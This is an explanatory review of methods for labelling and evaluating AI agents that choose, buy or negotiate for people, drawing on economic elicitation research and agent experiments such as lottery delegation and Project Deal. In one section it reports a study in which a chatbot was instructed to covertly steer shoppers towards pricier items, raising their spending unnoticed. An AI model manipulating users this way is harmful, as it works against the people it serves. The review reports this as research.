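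Bidding $10 is best because her bid determines whether she buys the mug, but not what she pays. Bidding $7 instead changes the result only if the price falls between $7 and $10, in which case she misses a mug she would have been glad to buy. If she bids $13, she will sometimes pay between $10 and $13 for a mug worth $10 to her.

Her average gain from a bid of *b* dollars, up to $20, is

(10*b* − *b*²/2) / 20,

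which is $2.50 for a bid of $10 and $2.275 for a bid of $7. The lower bid therefore costs her 22.5 cents. The same figure follows from the prices at which she loses out. They come up 15% of the time, and she then misses a gain of $1.50 on average. In general, the loss is (10 − *b*)²/40:

| Bid | Average gain | Average loss from not bidding $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.50 | None |
| $9 or $11 | $2.475 | 2.5 cents |
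| $7 or $13 | $2.275 | 22.5 cents |
| $5 or $15 | $1.875 | 62.5 cents |

The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost little. A participant who would rather save a minute's thought than earn 22 cents has little reason to work out whether the mug is worth $7 or $10. But an evaluator who records $7 when the mug is worth $10 will mislabel every offer priced between the two. Drawing the price from between $5 and $15 would double the cost of bidding $7, to 45 cents, but the participant might take the narrower range as a hint about what the mug should cost.

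### When people misread the rules

Economists can test a method of eliciting preferences by using it on something whose value they already know. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, did this with a card that participants could exchange for $2 in cash. Every participant should have stated a value of $2, but some didn't. Cason and Plott concluded that some participants had misunderstood the rules, and that economists shouldn't assume that every choice reveals a preference.

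Cason and Plott proposed that people mistook the procedure for an ordinary auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. In the mug example, someone who believed this would expect an average gain of (10 − *b*) × *b*/20 from a bid of *b* dollars. This gain is highest when she bids $5, half of what the mug is worth to her. The evaluator couldn't distinguish her from someone who understood the procedure and valued the mug at $5. Cason and Plott warned that such mistakes can look like evidence that preferences depend on how a question is framed.

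Later experiments support the finding more than the explanation. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the results, but found that the same misunderstanding could not explain people's choices in closely related versions of the task. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) used a price-list version to study people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The tendency remained strong among participants who valued a known sum correctly and could calculate what their choices would earn. Confusion about the rules therefore explains some odd answers, but people can give such answers even when they understand the rules.

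### Incentives that distort answers

Explaining the incentives more fully can make people's reports less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, showed this for beliefs rather than preferences. They told students the chance that the experimenter had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, say 80%, then asked them to report it, so an honest student only had to repeat the number.

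The binarized scoring rule set each student's chance of winning $8. A student who reported a chance *q* that the urn was red won with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 80% wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. A student who reports 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. Honest reporting therefore raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth eight cents on average.

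Every student heard that an accurate report would maximize the chance of winning. About 60 students took part in each of several versions, which differed in what else they learned about the incentives:

| What students learned | False reports |
|---|---|
| The chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator that worked out the overall chance | 32.5% |
| No figures, only that accuracy was best | 21.7% |

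When students saw the figures without the calculator, their false reports tended to move towards 50%. A report of exactly 50% gives a 75% chance of winning regardless of the urn, and some students wrote afterwards that they found this reassuring. In another version, students learned the figures gradually through feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

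Such distortions can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Men's reports were more overconfident than women's, which helped explain why men competed more, but this gap in confidence disappeared when participants had seen the figures behind the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review by the same three economists, concludes that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful answers.

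The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure shares a weakness with this rule. In both, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so small errors carry almost no penalty. But an experimenter can't solve the problem by leaving out the details of how payment works, because a participant who doesn't know that she will pay the drawn price may assume that she will pay her bid, which is the mistake Cason and Plott described.

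### When payment helps

The evidence Gneezy reviews suggests that payment reduces noise more reliably than it changes the average answer. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth examined 74 studies that varied the size of the incentive and found that incentives most often had no effect on average performance, though they tended to make the results less scattered. In another study Gneezy cites, attitudes to risk were more stable over time when researchers measured them with paid lottery choices instead of survey questions. More stable labels raise the ceiling on how well an agent can match them, which makes it easier for an evaluator to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one.

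Payment can also worsen performance. In one experiment, people who received a small payment for solving IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing, perhaps because the small sum made the task seem unimportant. Very large payments can make people so anxious that they perform worse. Money also does not remove systematic errors. When researchers in Nairobi offered participants more than a month's pay, they spent 40% longer on their answers but did little or no better. David Grether and Charles Plott expected preference reversals to shrink when they repeated the experiments with real money, but the reversals did not shrink.

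Gneezy and his colleagues also studied the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that standard economic theory rules out. They found that people's hypothetical choices over large sums predicted real choices over large sums better than real choices over small sums did. An evaluator who can't afford to buy plane tickets might therefore learn more from hypothetical choices between $1,000 tickets than from real choices between $2 snacks.

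Gneezy thinks payment is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. For example, he would accept unpaid answers to learn whether concern for fairness makes people give more to charity, but not to learn how much they give.

### The size of hypothetical bias

Economists usually express hypothetical bias as the ratio of the average amount people say they would pay to the average amount they actually pay. A ratio of 1 means no bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined the results of 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). They wrote that economists had long believed people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues combined the results of 87 studies in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (2020).

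| Source | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with a technique to reduce the bias | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| Atozou and colleagues, without one | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few studies found very large gaps. The ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data run from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said they would, to 25.08. In the larger collection, 90% of the ratios are below about 4. An overstatement of 35% to 60% is therefore more typical than a doubling or tripling.

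It is less clear what makes the bias larger or smaller. Murphy and colleagues reexamined a meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet, which had found less bias when people said what they would pay than when they said what they would accept. That result depended on two extreme values from one study, which had also used different methods for the real and hypothetical amounts. Meta-analyses also disagree about whether the bias is smaller for things people buy for themselves than for public goods such as a nature reserve. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians are almost identical, at 1.41 and 1.39.

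One result more relevant to agents is that Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options or accepted a stated price than in other formats, such as naming an amount. They suggest that choosing makes people consider the alternatives. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), which covered 131 studies, also found that asking people to choose between options was associated with less bias.

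Murphy and colleagues also reported that the bias grows with the stated amount. By one estimate, people who say they would pay $10 actually pay about $10, while those who say $32.50 pay about half that. Part of this pattern may be automatic, because exaggerating an answer makes it larger. The estimates also vary with the statistical model. A simpler model gave a ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.84 for a stated value of only $7.18.

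Paid and unpaid answers sometimes agree. In one study, what people said they would pay for a pint of strawberries was consistent with what they paid when they could buy some. In another, people deciding how to divide $10 with a stranger behaved much the same whether the $10 was real or imaginary. For measuring attitudes to risk, simple unpaid questions are sometimes a useful alternative to complicated paid ones. Gneezy expects the same to be true of time preferences, meaning how people weigh a smaller sum now against a larger one later, but he cites no data on this. Paid choices about time can also mislead, because a participant who doubts that the researcher will still pay in six months may take the money now even if she is patient.

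Hypothetical bias doesn't always change a label. Medium costs $150 more than Long. If the traveller says she would pay up to $500 more for the shorter layover, dividing by the median ratio of 1.41 gives about $355, so the label is still Medium. If she says $200, dividing by 1.41 gives about $142, and the label changes to Long. But the ratio describes averages and can't correct one person's answer, since this traveller may exaggerate by a factor of three or not at all. The evaluator can use it only as a reason to distrust labels where the stated value is close to the price difference.

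### Outcomes that nobody can pay out

Researchers can't give participants a new national park or a different career, and an evaluator can't give every traveller a trip to Washington. Economists have developed several ways to make answers more realistic when no money is at stake, mostly for putting a value on the environment.

The simplest method is a warning known as cheap talk. Before people answer, the researcher tells them that others tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them not to. Another method is to ask people who say yes how sure they are and count only those who are certain. In one study of a consumer product, more people said they would buy it than did, but the number who were "definitely sure" was statistically indistinguishable from the number who bought it. Penn and Hu found that both methods were associated with less bias.

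A corrected total can still contain wrong labels, however, and errors that cancel out in the total don't cancel out in a match rate. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would buy something, and only 40 of those 60 do. An evaluator who uses the answers as labels gets 20 labels wrong. She then changes the 20 least certain answers from yes to no, which makes the total right. But if ten of those 20 people do buy it, and ten of the 40 still labeled yes do not, 20 labels are still wrong.

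A third approach is to make the survey consequential, by giving people a reason to think their answers will affect what happens. For example, a government might use a survey to decide whether to build a park and raise taxes to pay for it. People then have a reason to answer carefully, but they can also be tempted to exaggerate. Someone who wants the park and expects others to pay for it has a reason to name a large sum. A yes-or-no question about a fixed tax reduces this temptation, because saying yes makes both the park and the tax more likely.

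Some researchers ask participants to sign an oath to tell the truth before they answer. Others use honesty priming, in which participants first do a task that brings honesty to mind. There is much less evidence on these methods than on cheap talk. Atozou and colleagues classified only 4 of their comparisons under honesty and 79 under cheap talk, so the low ratios for bias-reducing techniques as a group are very weak evidence about honesty methods.

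The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of travellers say they would pay $150 to avoid a 22-hour layover, but the average prediction was 50%. Those who said yes score ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and those who said no score ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

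Respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A traveller who hates layovers will give a higher estimate of how many people hate them than a traveller who doesn't mind them will. She should therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people share her answer, so that answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. The proof requires that many people answer, that they start from the same beliefs about the population, and that everyone else is honest.

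The truth serum and the oath both deal with insincerity, so neither does much for a traveller who honestly but wrongly believes she would pay $500. The truth serum also needs many people to answer the same question, so it is unsuitable for finding out what one person wants from her own inbox. Few participants could check the formula themselves, so the researcher has to ask them to trust that honesty is best.

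Unpaid answers can also improve if people get a chance to correct them. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers then showed them which choices were inconsistent according to the standard theory of choice under risk and let them revise their answers. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the theory's rules. Some students may have changed their answers because the researchers had implied that the first ones were wrong, so greater consistency doesn't prove that the revised answers were closer to what the students wanted.

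### Choosing between whole lives

Choices between whole lives are an extreme case because no researcher can give people the life they choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied how Americans trade income against a longer life. They showed about 3,000 people pairs of short biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The biographies came from 28 templates that described a person's work, family, friends and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as household income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90.

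Economists usually estimate how much people value a longer life from their behaviour, for example from the extra pay they accept for dangerous work. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that behaviour is not automatically the better evidence here. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways that affect pay, and the people who take them may care less about danger than most. Accepting such a job also reveals how someone values a longer life only if they can judge a small change in the risk of death. People judge such changes badly, and some who think life is priceless still forget to wear a seatbelt.

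The study can measure how consistent the answers are. Some participants saw the same pair again about four weeks later, and they chose the same life 74% of the time. Two different people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. Participants' choices also depended partly on which biography came first. *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), the registration for a companion study, describes further tests of whether such choices reflect underlying preferences. None of these tests can measure hypothetical bias, because nobody can observe which life the participants would choose if they had to live it.

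Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the pairs to the language model GPT-5.4 and asked it to choose as a person would. Its choices matched those of a randomly chosen participant about 68% of the time when it reasoned first and 66% when it didn't, more often than another participant's choices did. The model could have done this without knowing individuals well because, by the researchers' estimates, people answer as if at random 30% of the time, and on an average pair 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life.

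These estimates give a baseline and a ceiling. An agent that knew only which life most people prefer would match a person's choice about 71% of the time. An agent that knew each person's true preferences would match it about 85% of the time, because half of the random answers would agree with it by luck. GPT-5.4 was already close to the baseline, and knowledge of the individual could add at most 14 points. The researchers gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with answers to eight questions about matters such as money, work and risk, but this made no meaningful difference.

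### Labelling an agent's picks

Flights are much easier to pay for than lives, but the evaluator has to design the payment carefully. If the evaluator gives the traveller whichever ticket she picks, price no longer matters to her and she will presumably take Short. The evaluator should instead give her a budget of, say, $1,400 and let her keep the change, which would be $500 with Long, $350 with Medium and nothing with Short. Even then, she may spend a gift more freely than her own money. Atozou and colleagues found only six comparisons in which researchers had used participants' own money to reduce bias, so there is little evidence on how much this matters.

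The traveller should choose from the same menu as the agent. Asking her to name prices instead can lead to preference reversals and, according to the meta-analyses, more hypothetical bias. A price list is more useful if the agent has to decide how much of her money to spend, because a single choice doesn't show whether she would still want Medium if it cost another $50. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure is more precise than a price list, but few travellers know to within a few dollars what a shorter layover is worth to them, and the procedure gives them little reason to work it out.

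The evaluator can explain in one sentence, without a formula, that any menu may turn out to be the real one. To check that travellers have understood, she can borrow Cason and Plott's idea of including an item with a known answer. For example, one menu could contain two tickets that are identical except that one costs $200 more. A traveller who picks the more expensive ticket and gives up $200 of change has probably misread the menu or the rules, so that traveller's other labels deserve less trust. Repeating a menu with the tickets in a different order would show whether a traveller favours the top of the list.

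For many of an agent's tasks, the evaluator can give the user's choice real consequences without prize money. If the agent drafts a letter, the evaluator can show the user several drafts and send the one she picks. If it books a restaurant, the evaluator can book the table she chooses. These consequences cost the evaluator almost nothing, and they are the same ones the agent's choice would have had.

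## Paid experiments in which an AI agent chooses for someone

Few studies combine an AI agent, real money and the person's own choice in one test. The most complete is the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang. Other paid experiments record what people end up with after an agent negotiates for them or advises them, and they reveal problems that a match rate can miss.

### Lotteries chosen from an instruction or from past choices

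Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online in early 2026. Each participant went through four steps:

1. She chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs.
2. She wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for her. She could see her earlier choices as she wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
3. She decided whether an agent acting for her should receive her choices or her instruction.
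4. She made her own choices from 13 new pairs that resembled the earlier ones.

The new choices were the ground truth. Ellis and Huang kept this from participants, because someone who knew might have chosen whatever fitted her instruction to make the agent look accurate. Of the 296 people who finished, they left out six whose instructions contained no information about their preferences (one wrote "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text that they might not have written. For each of the remaining 267, they used Claude Opus 4.5 to run one agent that had the earlier choices and another that had the instruction. Both agents picked from the 13 new pairs.

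Participants received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus. For each person, Ellis and Huang had four sets of picks from the new pairs: her own, one from each of the two agents, and a second copy of the set from the agent she had chosen to rely on. They drew one set at random, then one of its 13 picks, and played that lottery to determine her bonus.

This gave participants a reason to be honest at each step. Their own later choices might decide the bonus, so they did best to pick the lottery they would rather play. A misleading instruction could have left them with a lottery they disliked. Deciding to rely on an agent raised the chance that its picks would count from one in four to one in two, so participants had a reason to name the agent they expected to choose better. The incentive for the earlier choices was less direct. Ellis and Huang never played out those lotteries, so the choices affected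 the bonus only through what the agent inferred from them. A participant who expected the agent to be too cautious might therefore have gained by exaggerating her taste for risk.

The incentives were also small. Each choice that participants later made themselves had a one in 52 chance of deciding their bonus. In one pair, the lotteries' average payouts differed by 36 cents, so picking the lower one cost less than a cent on average. In the pair with the largest difference, $7.50, picking the lower one cost about 14 cents.

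### Match rates above the baseline

Ellis and Huang predicted the new choices in two other ways. They had Claude write an instruction for each participant based on her earlier choices, and gave the instruction to an agent. They also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to the same earlier choices.

| Basis for predicting the new choices | Match rate | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
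| No information about the person | 65% | 0 |
| The person's own instruction | 71% | 6 |
| An instruction written by AI from her past choices | 73% | 8 |
| Her past choices | 74% | 9 |
| A standard risk model fitted to her past choices | 75% | 10 |

Past choices were about one and a half times as informative as the person's instruction, though the two results differ by only three points. Past choices raised the 65% baseline by nine points, to 74%, and the instruction raised it by six, to 71%.

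The results also depend on the kind of question. In two easy pairs, nearly everybody should want the same lottery. One of these offered a coin toss between $15 and $11.50, or a 25% chance of $15.50 with a 75% chance of $2.50. Five hard pairs had similar average payouts and no obvious answer. The other six tested for patterns like the Allais paradox. For example, one of the earlier pairs offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4, and another offered a 25% chance of $3 or a 20% chance of $4. Under standard economic theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change which option a person prefers, but many people choose the certain $3 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4 in the second.

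| Kind of pair | Instruction | Past choices | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (2 pairs) | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Allais-type (6 pairs) | 66% | 70% | 72% |
| Hard (5 pairs) | 67% | 69% | 70% |

The easy pairs raise every score but reveal little about individual taste. On the other 11 pairs, where tastes differ most, the match rate was about 66% with the instruction and 70% with past choices. The uninformed model's rate also falls, to about 59%, if it did as well on the easy pairs as the agent with past choices. On that assumption, the instruction added about eight points on the 11 pairs and past choices added about 11.

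The risk model did as well as the language model, since the difference between 75% and 74% is within the range of chance. The risk model describes a person with two numbers, one for caution and one for consistency. An evaluator could use such a model as a second baseline, because an agent's greater complexity brings no benefit if the agent can't beat it. However, the model only works for lotteries, and a formula of this kind couldn't use written information such as a traveller's emails.

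### How repeatable the choices were

The highest score an agent could reach on this test is unknown because Ellis and Huang never asked participants about the same pair twice, so the nine-point gain is hard to interpret. Past choices supplied nine of a possible 20 points if a perfect agent could reach 85%, but nine of 11 if it could reach only 76%. The hard pairs probably lower the maximum, because Ellis and Huang took most of the earlier ones from a study by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva of people who answer the same question differently when asked again.

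The risk model allows a rough estimate, since it measures how consistent each person is. It assumes that winning *x* dollars is worth

*u*(*x*) = (*x* + 0.01)^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*),

where a higher *ρ* (rho) means more caution. The chance that the person picks lottery A over lottery B is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*μ*(*U*ₐ − *U*ᵦ))),

where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are the average values of *u* for the two lotteries and a higher *μ* (mu) means more consistency. At *μ* = 0, she tosses a coin.

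Most participants had a *ρ* between 0 and 1, and the median values in that group were 0.34 for *ρ* and 5.9 for *μ*. One pair offers a choice between a coin toss that pays $3 or $1 and a safer lottery that usually pays $2 and has the same average. A hypothetical participant with exactly those median values would prefer the safer lottery, but by the formula she would pick it only 55% of the time. Over all 13 new pairs, an agent that had both of her values and always picked the lottery she was more likely to choose would match her about 74% of the time.

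The agents achieved almost exactly that, so they may have had little room to improve. But the calculation describes one hypothetical person, and some participants were more consistent than that person while others were less. The model also counts any preference it can't express as inconsistency, which could make the estimate too low. Asking each participant a few of the questions twice would have given a better estimate.

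### Why the instructions were less informative

An agent using participants' own instructions matched only 70% of the choices they had already made, although participants could see those choices as they wrote. An agent using instructions that Claude wrote from the same information matched 80%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for participants' instructions. The gap between a participant's two agents tended to be smaller when her instruction was closer in meaning to Claude's.

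Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. An agent given just two past choices matched people as often as one given the full instruction.

Some participants might instead have described how they would like to choose. Someone who writes "always take the safe option" after gambling four times may have expressed herself badly, or she may regret the gambles. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it treats her later choices as correct. This standard also favours past choices over instructions, since past and later choices are the same kind of evidence. The instructions might have done better if participants had reviewed each later choice and said whether they stood by it.

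Past choices also had an advantage because the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Two of the 13 new pairs were earlier pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten, and most of the others were slight variations. An agent booking travel seldom has such close precedents. Ten past choices about layovers reveal little about which hotel a traveller wants, but she could describe both preferences in one sentence.

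Participants who showed more Allais-type patterns were harder to predict. Ellis and Huang estimate that for someone who showed none of these patterns, the agent given the instruction matched 77% of choices and the agent given past choices matched 78%. For someone who showed all four patterns the experiment could detect, the figures were 61% and 67%. This increase in the gap between the agents was only marginally significant with Claude, but it was clear when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. A participant who tossed a coin on every question would show each pattern or its reverse half the time, so some of the people who showed these patterns may have answered inconsistently. That would explain why both agents did worse, but not why the gap between them grew.

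Lotteries are unusually simple decisions because everything that matters appears on the screen as a number. Ellis and Huang point out that their setting also leaves out the pull of immediate rewards and the wish to make a good impression, two common reasons why people's choices differ from what they say. They write that when these are present, the person's true preference is unclear, which makes it difficult to evaluate an agent.

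### Choosing between two agents

When participants decided which agent to rely on, 61% picked the one with their past choices. Only 56% picked the agent that later matched them better, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.133). Past choices worked better for about half of the participants and the instruction for about a quarter, so always sending the choices would have been more successful than letting participants decide.

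Part of this is bad luck. Ellis and Huang decided which agent was better from 13 choices per person, and using past choices gave an average advantage of less than half a choice. Participants could not have foreseen which agent would happen to get one more right.

Participants' beliefs about the agents are stronger evidence that they misjudged them. Ellis and Huang paid participants 25 cents for each correct guess of how many choices an agent would match. Those who relied on their instruction expected the agent using it to do better than the one using their past choices, but on average it did worse. Their instructions were also less accurate than those written by participants who relied on their past choices. That second group was right about which agent was better on average, but greatly overestimated the difference. When asked to explain their decision, 76% of participants mentioned what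 the AI could do, and only 49% mentioned how well they themselves could communicate.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 people, found a similar mismatch. Participants preferred an AI that advised them, but groups earned the most when they could delegate their decisions to an AI. Asking users which agent serves them best therefore measures their opinion of the agents, which can be a poor guide to how well the agents perform.

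### When the instruction and the choices disagree

Ellis and Huang also tested an agent that had both the instruction and the past choices. With Claude, the two sources led to different predictions in 891 of 3,471 cases. Each pair contains only two lotteries, so exactly one prediction was right in each of these cases. The overall match rates imply that the prediction from past choices was right about 56% of the time, but Claude followed the instruction about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction in about half of the cases where its predictions differed. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference between the models comes from how the two companies train them.

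Giving an agent more information therefore doesn't guarantee a higher match rate, since the rate also depends on how the model resolves conflicts in that information. If the participant's later choices are the ground truth, following an instruction that conflicts with them is a mistake. But a participant who tells her agent never to gamble may want it to follow that rule even when she wouldn't, and this test would count following the rule as a failure.

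### Agents that negotiate from instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied how much an agent's results depend on who writes its instructions. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying a used Toyota and another for selling it, and their agents bargained with other participants' agents. If the agents failed to agree, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $20,500, for example, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. Participants earned a bonus based on their average gain in the two roles, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

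As in the market experiments Vernon Smith had in mind, the researchers assigned everybody the same goal, which was to get as much of the $4,000 as possible. Differences in taste should therefore not have affected the results, yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly with each other. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no access to them, while a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%.

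Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal. When users write their own instructions, an agent's score depends partly on this ability. If one group of users tries agent A and another tries agent B, the agent with the more fluent users may score higher even if it is no better. Having each user instruct both agents avoids this problem but doesn't show how either agent would do for people who write poor instructions, so an evaluator would also need to report how scores vary between users.

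### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let people trade their own belongings according to their own wishes, whereas in the car negotiation the researchers decided what participants should want. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, each let an agent buy and sell for them in an office marketplace for a week. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

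One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately the agent had modelled his taste, but noted that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. A preference label depends heavily on the question the evaluator asks. The agent passes if she asks which snowboard he likes, but presumably fails if she asks what he would buy today. A record of his past purchases would make the mistake look like a success, because he had once bought that board. People's choices depend on what they already have, so a label should come from a choice made in the same circumstances as the agent's.

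Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals it never carried out. In two of them, it assigned each participant at random to either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus did better on most measures:

| Measure | Advantage of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
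| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median item sold for $12, so these price differences are substantial. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Simulated negotiations support the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations. In another example from the study, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. The buyer could spot that mistake from the receipt, but a seller who gets $38 for a bike can't tell from the deal that a better agent would have got $65.

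### Satisfaction with a worse deal

After the trading ended, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets without saying which one was real, and asked for their opinions. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

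Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence supports this only tentatively. The survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus, because 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, Opus's advantage in each role could have cancelled out in the average rating.

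Participants were also judging deals that never happened. The only market with real deals used Opus for everyone, so nobody actually had to sell a bike for $38. A seller who had to might have thought harder about the price. The participants had also volunteered to try their own employer's product, which may have made them more generous than ordinary customers.

Even so, satisfaction is a poor measure of how good a price the agent got here. Statistical comparisons of the same items across markets showed the gap in prices, but the ratings barely differed. People can say whether they are happy with $38 for a bike, and that matters if they mainly wanted to clear out a garage. But their happiness can't show whether the agent could have sold it for more. To find out, an evaluator needs a comparison, such as a second agent selling the same item.

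Project Deal and *Agentic Interactions* seem to differ on whether an agent's instructions or its model matters more. In Project Deal, some participants asked for aggressive bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, and the model made more difference. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas and colleagues found that the instructions mattered a great deal, while better models made little difference. However, the two experiments measured different things. Imas and colleagues had participants write and test a full strategy, then analysed its wording in detail. Anthropic sorted short interviews into aggressive and not aggressive, which would miss most of what separates a good instruction from a bad one.

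### Advice that changes the purchase

An agent that only gives advice can also affect what people buy. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon, and let them keep what they didn't spend. They randomly assigned participants to shop with ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

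People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search, but the items they bought had no better ratings from Amazon customers. The increase in spending was largest with the steering version, averaging more than €1. Chatbot users also reported less trust and found the task harder, so the extra spending doesn't seem to reflect greater confidence in the advice. Those with the steering version did not notice the steering.

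Zac and Gal attribute the effect to which products the chatbots showed people and how they described them. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots drew attention to well-known brands, which often cost more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language. It told one person shopping for a black T-shirt that paying a little more might save money in the long run.

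The finding about spending is stronger than the finding about quality, because a star rating averages other customers' opinions and is therefore close to a third-person label. Some shoppers may have liked the branded shirt enough to justify another euro, but only they could have said so, ideally after wearing it for a few weeks.

For an evaluator, the main difficulty is that the agent can change the choice that serves as its label. Suppose 100 people are shopping for a T-shirt (the figures are invented). Left to themselves, 40 would buy a branded shirt and 60 a cheaper unbranded one. An agent recommends the branded shirt to everybody and persuades half of the 60:

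| Label | Purchases of the branded shirt | The agent's match rate |
|---|---|---|
| What people would have bought without the agent | 40 | 40% |
| What people bought after its advice | 70 | 70% |

The agent gained 30 points by persuading shoppers, without learning anything about them. Any test that counts accepted recommendations as correct has this weakness.

Ellis and Huang collected people's choices before they saw any of the agents' picks, so the picks could not influence those choices. But a choice made without the agent isn't always the better label. If the agent points out a 22-hour layover that the traveller had overlooked, her new choice is better informed than her old one. The shoppers in the comparison group were not free of influence either, because search results also influence people. One way to separate information from persuasion is to give the person the same facts in neutral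 wording, with no recommendation, and see whether she makes the same choice.

Zac and Gal's random assignment shows how much an agent shifts spending on average. It can't identify which shoppers' choices the agent changed, because nobody observes what each shopper would have bought without the agent.

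## Records of what people do

The experiments with agents collected new choices from people who knew they were in a study. Online services already hold far larger records of what their users click, buy, write and vote for. An evaluator can hide the latest entry in someone's record, ask an agent to predict it, and use the entry as the label without asking the user anything. The label is first-person because the user produced it, but it records an act, and people act for many reasons besides preference.

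### Predicting what the user wrote or chose

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) contains seven tasks of this kind, built from existing archives. In one, a model is given a researcher's new paper and must identify which of two other papers the researcher cited in it. In others, it picks the tag a user gave to a film, predicts the star rating that went with a product review, or writes a headline, paper title or email subject line, with the user's own version as the label. The model can draw on the user's earlier entries, such as a journalist's past articles and headlines.

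Salemi and colleagues trained a small language model on each task and tested it on users it had not seen in training:

| Task and measure | No example | Example picked at random from all users | Examples from the user's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, share correct | 51.8% | 53.9% | 73.4% |
| Film tag, share correct | 46.8% | 44.2% | 55.6% |
| Star rating, average error in stars | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.246 |
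| Email subject, word overlap | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.587 |
| News headline, word overlap | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.186 |

A researcher's own papers clearly help to predict what they will cite. Personalization can do little to improve predictions of star ratings, because the review itself usually reveals the rating. For email subjects, the user's own record raised the score by 0.208, but an example picked at random from all users raised it by 0.094, so nearly half of the gain required no knowledge of the individual.

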